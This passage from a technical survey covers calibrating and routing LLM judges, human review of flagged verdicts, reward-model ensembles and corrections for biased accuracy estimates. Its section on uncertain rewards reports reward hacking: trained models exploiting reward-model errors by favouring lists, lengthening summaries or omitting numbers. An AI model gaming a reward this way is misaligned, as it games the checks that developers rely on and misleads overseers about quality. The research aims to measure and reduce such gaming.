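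Labels can also go out of date. When Qi and colleagues made the judge at Indeed check each claim separately, its measured accuracy fell from 95.6% to 82.1% on whether details match the source, and from 100% to 91.4% on logical coherence. They attribute the drop to labels that reflected older, looser guidelines, and a review confirmed that 67 labels were outdated. A user who calibrated the threshold on the old labels would have counted correct verdicts as errors and rejected far more verdicts than necessary.

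The outdated labels probably don't explain the whole decline. Each check has about 475 items, so the two declines amount to roughly 105 more disagreements between the judge's verdicts and the labels. Even if all 67 outdated labels were in these two checks, about a third of the new disagreements would remain. Some of those are likely to be real mistakes by the judge.

Reviewing cases where a judge disagrees with the labels is an efficient way to find bad labels, but correcting only those labels biases the calibration set. It fixes cases where the judge was right and the label was wrong but leaves those where both were wrong, so the measured error rate can only fall. A reviewer who relabels a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts finds both kinds of mistake.

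## What is done with rejected judgements

After rejecting a verdict, a user can ask a better judge, give the same judge more evidence, ask a person, or leave the item unassessed. How much each option helps depends on why the judge was uncertain. A better judge may have knowledge that the first one lacked, but it can't settle a question on which people disagree.

### A stronger judge

In a cascade, a cheap judge assesses every item, and only the uncertain ones go on to a more expensive judge. Jung and colleagues built one from Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, each with its own calibrated threshold. The cascade rejects a comparison only if all three judges are too uncertain. With a target of 80% agreement with people on Chatbot Arena, it accepted 79.1% of comparisons, and the two cheaper judges gave 88.1% of the accepted verdicts. GPT-4 assessed about 30% of all comparisons. It decided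 about 9%, and the cascade rejected the other 20.9%.

The table shows a cheaper version that uses one prompt per judge instead of five. Its cost is given relative to that of judging every comparison once with GPT-4.

| Judges | Agreement with people | Coverage | Runs that met the 80% target | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone, no rejection | 77.8% | 100% | 13.9% | 1 |
| Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 80.2% | 77.6% | 90.5% | 0.215 |
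| Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8×7B, GPT-3.5 | 80.3% | 68.3% | 90.8% | 0.126 |

The cascade without GPT-4 reached the same agreement but accepted fewer comparisons. These costs include only calls to OpenAI's models, so the true savings are somewhat smaller. The 22.4% of comparisons that the cascade with GPT-4 rejected would account for almost all of its cost, since each needed a GPT-4 call. Detecting early which comparisons the cascade will end up rejecting would probably save more than improving the cheap judges.

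A cascade needs calibrated thresholds even more than a single judge does. On TL;DR, accepting every verdict with confidence of at least 0.90 met the 90% target in 42% of runs with GPT-4 alone, but never with a cascade. Mistral-7B, the most overconfident of the three judges, gave 59.6% of the cascade's accepted verdicts, and no better judge checked them.

Xu and colleagues used a reward model, rather than a cheap judge, to make the first judgement. The model compares pairs of responses and uses SNGP to estimate how far each pair is from its training data. They sent the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. As a control, they sent it the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

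| Benchmark | Pairs sent | Accuracy: uncertain pairs | Accuracy: random pairs | Time: uncertain pairs | Time: random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s | 107 s |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s | 208 s |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 s | 361 s |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s | 541 s |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s | 1,113 s |
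| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s | 518 s |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 s | 1,979 s |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s | 2,615 s |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s | 5,642 s |

On RewardBench, routing the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs gave two-thirds of the improvement from routing all of them (3.3 of 5.0 percentage points). On RM-Bench, routing the most uncertain 44.1% gave 69% of the improvement, while random routing gave 45%, roughly its share of the pairs.

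Comparing methods by number of calls slightly overstates the benefit of uncertainty routing, because DeepSeek-R1 takes longer on uncertain pairs. On RewardBench, the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs took 540 seconds, 50% longer than the same number of random pairs. Random routing could handle 42.5% of pairs in about the same time and score 89.1%. Uncertainty routing therefore leads by 1.5 points for equal time, compared with 2.4 points for equal calls.

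Combining the two models can also be more accurate than using either alone. On RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, the reward model judged 95.8% of pairs correctly and DeepSeek-R1 95.5%, but routing 42.5% of the whole benchmark raised the chat score to 98.3%. The two models evidently made different mistakes on these questions, and the uncertainty score helped to choose between them.

The benefit was much smaller when Xu and colleagues used the system to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, and training favoured those with the largest average reward advantage over the other three. A verdict from DeepSeek-R1 counted as a large fixed advantage, and a tie counted as zero.

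| Training signal | Arena-Hard win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.5% | 22.3% | 7.47 |
| Reward model only | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| Most uncertain 18.3% of pairs sent | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
| Random 17.5% of pairs sent | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

Uncertainty routing had the highest win rate on all three benchmarks, but it beat the plain reward model by at most 1.7 points, and some of that lead may be chance. On Arena-Hard, random routing with fewer calls scored 26.5% and 27.7%, which is worse than using no judge, even though it replaced some of the reward model's verdicts with those of a more accurate judge. A gain of one or two points is hard to interpret when results vary this much.

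### More evidence

A factual judge may be uncertain because it doesn't know the answer, which a web search can supply. When the first verdict is uncertain, the two-threshold system in Badshah and colleagues' *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* searches the web with the original question and adds the top three results to the prompt. The table shows coverage without and with this step, for a 20% error target.

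| Answers from | Judge | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | 47% → 91% | 1% → 14% | 4% → 100% | 0% → 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 59% → 100% | 7% → 82% | 3% → 100% | 5% → 74% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | 87% → 100% | 14% → 81% | 15% → 100% | 35% → 86% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-8B | 82% → 99% | 22% → 47% | 8% → 48% | 27% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-14B | 84% → 100% | 12% → 51% | 15% → 77% | 24% → 53% |

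The gains are large, but the thresholds come from the uncorrected search over pairs, so the error guarantee is weaker than it looks. Retrieval helped most on PopQA, where the judges could accept almost nothing from memory. The smallest judge gained little on NQ-Open and HotpotQA, perhaps because it couldn't use the pages well. Retrieval also made the judge more uncertain on 14% to 29% of items, and the second threshold rejects these items if their uncertainty is too high.

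The system searches only when it can't accept a verdict without searching, but this happens more often than the table suggests. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B could accept 87% of verdicts without searching if it had only one threshold. In the two-step system, it accepted about 45% that way and searched for the rest. The calibration maximises coverage and ignores the price of a search. When several pairs of thresholds give equal coverage, the published algorithm keeps the pair with the strictest first threshold, which causes the most searches. A user who pays for each search could instead keep the pair with the loosest first threshold without losing coverage.

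### Human review

VERDI, which scores a judge's written reasoning, can select verdicts for people to review. Qi and colleagues tested this on three of Indeed's checks with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. VERDI flagged 17.6% to 22.9% of the verdicts, and these included 71.1% to 87.7% of the judge's errors.

Those figures don't give the accuracy of the whole system, because reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they are right 95% of the time. If the judge's accuracy is $a$, the share of verdicts flagged is $f$ and the share of errors caught is $h$, then

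$$\text{system accuracy} = 1 - (1-a)(1-h) - 0.05f.$$

The first subtraction is for errors VERDI misses, and the second is for reviewers' mistakes. For example, when the judge checks whether details match the source, it makes 163 errors per 1,000 verdicts. VERDI flags 229 verdicts, including 143 of the errors, and misses the other 20. The reviewers get about 11 of the 229 wrong, which leaves 31 wrong verdicts and an accuracy of 96.9%.

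| What the judge checks | Judge alone | Flagged | Errors caught | With review of flagged verdicts | With review of as many random verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether claims have support in the source | 83.0% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% |
| Whether details match the source | 83.7% | 22.9% | 87.7% | 96.9% | 86.3% |
| Whether the content is relevant | 88.3% | 22.2% | 79.3% | 96.5% | 89.8% |

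The system accuracy in the first row could be about a point too low. Qi and colleagues report that 95.3% of the unflagged verdicts on that check were right, but their other figures imply 94.0%. The reported value gives a system accuracy of 95.2%.

Reviewers may well be less accurate on flagged items than on others, because items that are hard for the judge are often hard for people too. If reviewers are right on only 85% of these items, the system's accuracy is between 92% and 95%. Review still clearly improves accuracy, because the judge is right on only 31% to 58% of the flagged verdicts.

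Qi and colleagues chose the threshold that maximises the share of errors flagged minus the share of correct verdicts flagged (Youden's index). If they chose it on the same labelled verdicts that they used to measure the result, new data would probably give slightly worse figures. Youden's index also ignores the cost of a review, so a user who knows that cost would do better to choose the threshold that minimises expected cost. The reported results also come from checks on which VERDI works well. When GPT-4.1-mini judged whether a text overpromises, VERDI's ranking was worse than chance, so it would be better to review the same number of verdicts chosen at random.

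### Uncertain rewards in training and selection

During training, a developer may need millions of rewards and can't have people check the doubtful ones. The developer can instead drop uncertain rewards, give them less weight, or subtract a penalty from them.

Dropping an uncertain answer means the model learns nothing from it. Penalizing the answer instead lowers its score below that of a familiar answer with the same average reward, so training steers the model away from the uncertain one. Giving uncertain answers less weight is safe if the weight scales the training update, but not if it multiplies the raw reward. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so rewards can be negative, and halving a reward of −3 raises it to −1.5, which makes the uncertain answer look better.

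The usual penalty comes from an ensemble of reward models. If $\bar r$ is their mean reward for an answer and $s^2$ is the variance, the penalised reward is

$$\tilde r = \bar r - \lambda s^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Some developers subtract a multiple of the standard deviation instead, and others simply take the lowest reward in the ensemble. In this invented example, five models score two answers to the same prompt:

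| Answer | Rewards | Mean | Variance | Penalised, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| B | 5.0, 4.0, 3.0, 0.5, 0.0 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

B ranks higher by mean reward, but A ranks higher by both the penalised reward and the lowest reward. This difference matters most in best-of-N selection, where the developer samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grows, it becomes more likely that at least one answer has a high reward by mistake.

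Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested these rules in an artificial setting in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgement. It labelled the training data for much smaller reward models, then scored the answers those models selected. They also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate human disagreement.

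With up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles of five reward models improved the final score by up to about 30% when labels were clean and 75% when they were noisy. The penalty and the lowest-reward rule prevented over-optimisation, in which true quality falls while the reward keeps rising. The plain mean did not prevent it when labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, the penalty and the lowest-reward rule reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point, stopped it. Without an ensemble, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as large, and the final score was lower.

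*Helping or Herding?* reached a less favourable conclusion about penalising uncertainty, using human preference data. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean reward was usually no better than using the mean alone, so the benefit of ensembles came mainly from averaging. A larger reward model rated the selected summaries above ordinary ones 85.3% of the time when a single reward model selected them, 87.3% with five models that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five models pretrained separately.

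Ensembles also failed to stop several forms of reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards by exploiting the reward model's errors. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. All the models in the ensemble rewarded these features, so there was no disagreement to penalise. The two studies are compatible if ensembles remove errors that vary between training runs but keep those that all the models learn from the same data.

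Later work reduced the compute that ensembles need. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one reward model with three output heads performed about as well in reinforcement learning as three separate models. This design doesn't help when all the heads make the same error, which may happen more often than with separate models because the heads share a network.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, explain how the different rules are related. They imagine an adversary who may replace the ensemble's distribution of rewards with a worse one, but pays a price $\beta$ for moving away from it. The lowest total that the adversary can reach is

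$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr].$$

If $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can't change anything and $\tilde r$ is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\tilde r$ becomes the lowest reward in the ensemble. If the rewards follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, $\tilde r$ is exactly the mean minus $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

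Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $\beta$ to the coefficient of the KL penalty so that developers don't have to tune $\lambda$. They concede that the two quantities have different roles and need not be equal. There is reason for caution, because in experiments from 2023 Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01, which would make $\lambda$ equal to 50, whereas the best value of $\lambda$ in their best-of-N experiments was 0.5.

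A strong variance penalty can also push an answer's score below the reward from every model in the ensemble. For answer B with $\beta = 0.5$, the exact formula gives 0.65, but the variance penalty gives −1.3, which is below the lowest of the five rewards. The derivation shows what each rule assumes, but experiments are needed to show which rule works best.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) replaces the ensemble with a measure of how unusual an answer is. The method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for typical answers, which requires prompts but no human labels. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so its squared error is used as the measure of uncertainty, and a multiple of it is subtracted from the reward. Computing this error takes about as much compute as computing the reward. The method can penalise an answer even when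 every member of an ensemble would overrate it.

They trained the network only on answers to school maths problems from GSM8K, then tested the penalty on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any number of samples, then the accuracy at 512 samples.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
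| Penalty only | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline from extra samples, and combining it with the reward model did best. On the other two sets, choosing the most typical answer without the reward model worked better than the combination. The results on those two sets may therefore reflect a poor reward model more than a good estimate of its uncertainty. Choosing typical answers is also risky for tasks where the best answer is unusual.

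*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking with down-weighting. That experiment used GridWorld, a simple simulated environment, so it is weak evidence about language models. *RewardUQ* points out that most studies of uncertain rewards try only one way of estimating the uncertainty. This makes it hard to tell, when a penalty fails, whether the penalty or the estimate caused the failure.

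### Averages over accepted verdicts

Discarding a judge's uncertain verdicts and averaging the rest gives a biased estimate of a model's overall quality, even if every accepted verdict is right. Judges tend to reject hard items, and the models they assess also do worse on hard items. The remaining items are therefore easier than the full test, and the average tends to be too high.

In an invented example, two models answer the same 1,000 questions. The judge accepts 90% of its verdicts on easy questions and 30% on hard ones, and all the accepted verdicts are right.

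| | Questions | Accepted | Model A's accuracy | Model B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 540 | 90% | 85% |
| Hard | 400 | 120 | 50% | 70% |
| All questions | 1,000 | – | 74.0% | 79.0% |
| Accepted verdicts only | – | 660 | 82.7% | 82.3% |

Both models look better than they are, and model A appears slightly ahead although model B is five points better. A guarantee on the judge's error rate wouldn't prevent this, because the judge made no errors.

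Coverage can also differ between the models being judged. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, a 20% error target and web retrieval, Badshah and colleagues' system accepted 86% of verdicts on Qwen3-8B's answers to HotpotQA but only 53% on Llama-3.1-70B's. Averaging each model's accepted verdicts would compare the two models on different sets of questions.

If the accepted verdicts are reliable, the user can remove the bias by having people label a random sample of the rejected items. With coverage $c$, the corrected accuracy is

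$$\hat\theta = c\,\hat\theta_{\text{accepted}} + (1-c)\,\hat\theta_{\text{rejected}}.$$

Model A is right on 57.1% of the rejected questions. Weighting the accepted and rejected questions by their shares gives 0.66 × 0.827 + 0.34 × 0.571 = 0.74, which is Model A's true accuracy. With labels for 100 of the rejected questions, the 95% margin of error on this estimate is about 3.3 percentage points.

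Accepted verdicts usually contain errors as well, and these cancel out only if the judge wrongly approves as many answers as it wrongly rejects. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compares corrections that use all the judge's verdicts and a labelled sample. Let $q_1$ be the share of correct answers that the judge approves, and $q_0$ the share of incorrect answers that it marks as incorrect. If a model's true accuracy is $\theta$, the share of its answers that the judge approves is

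$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

With $\theta = 0.74$, $q_1 = 0.95$ and $q_0 = 0.70$, the judge approves 78.1% of answers, about four points too many. The Rogan-Gladen correction, which comes from medical testing, solves the equation for $\theta$:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1} = \frac{0.481}{0.65} = 0.74.$$

The denominator is Youden's index for the judge. When it is near zero, small mistakes in $q_0$ and $q_1$ cause huge mistakes in the result. A method called PPI++ avoids this by starting from the labelled sample and using the judge only to adjust it:

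$$\hat\theta = \bar y + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{labelled}}).$$

Here $\bar y$ is the model's accuracy on the labelled sample, and $p_{\text{all}}$ and $p_{\text{labelled}}$ are the judge's approval rates on the unlabelled answers and on the sample. If 72% of the sampled answers are correct and the judge approves 76% of them but 78.1% of the rest, the sample was probably a little harder than the full set. The best $\lambda$ for this judge is about 0.73, which gives an accuracy estimate of 73.5%. With this judge's verdicts on a large unlabelled set, 200 labels are about as informative as 380 would be alone. If a judge is useless, the best $\lambda$ is zero and the estimate is the labelled average.

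The labelled set should include answers from each model under comparison, because a judge may assess one model's answers better than another's. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, using Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and a Rogan-Gladen correction that used one labelled set for both models put it 33 points behind. A shared correction couldn't suit both models because the judge's Youden's index was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

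PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with a 95% interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that narrowly excludes the true value. PPI++ should be nearly unbiased when the labelled sample is random, so the labelled questions may have been unrepresentative by chance.

Uncertainty scores can still make the labelling more efficient. Suppose 5% of the accepted verdicts and 40% of the rejected ones are wrong, with errors equally common in both directions, and the user can collect 100 labels. At 66% coverage, a plain random sample would take about 34 labels from the rejected part and give the average a standard error of 4.1 points. Taking 60 labels from the rejected part and weighting each part by its true size reduces this to 3.6 points. A plain random sample would need about 130 labels to match that. The other 40 labels have to come from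 accepted verdicts, because checking only the rejected ones would miss the judge's confident mistakes.
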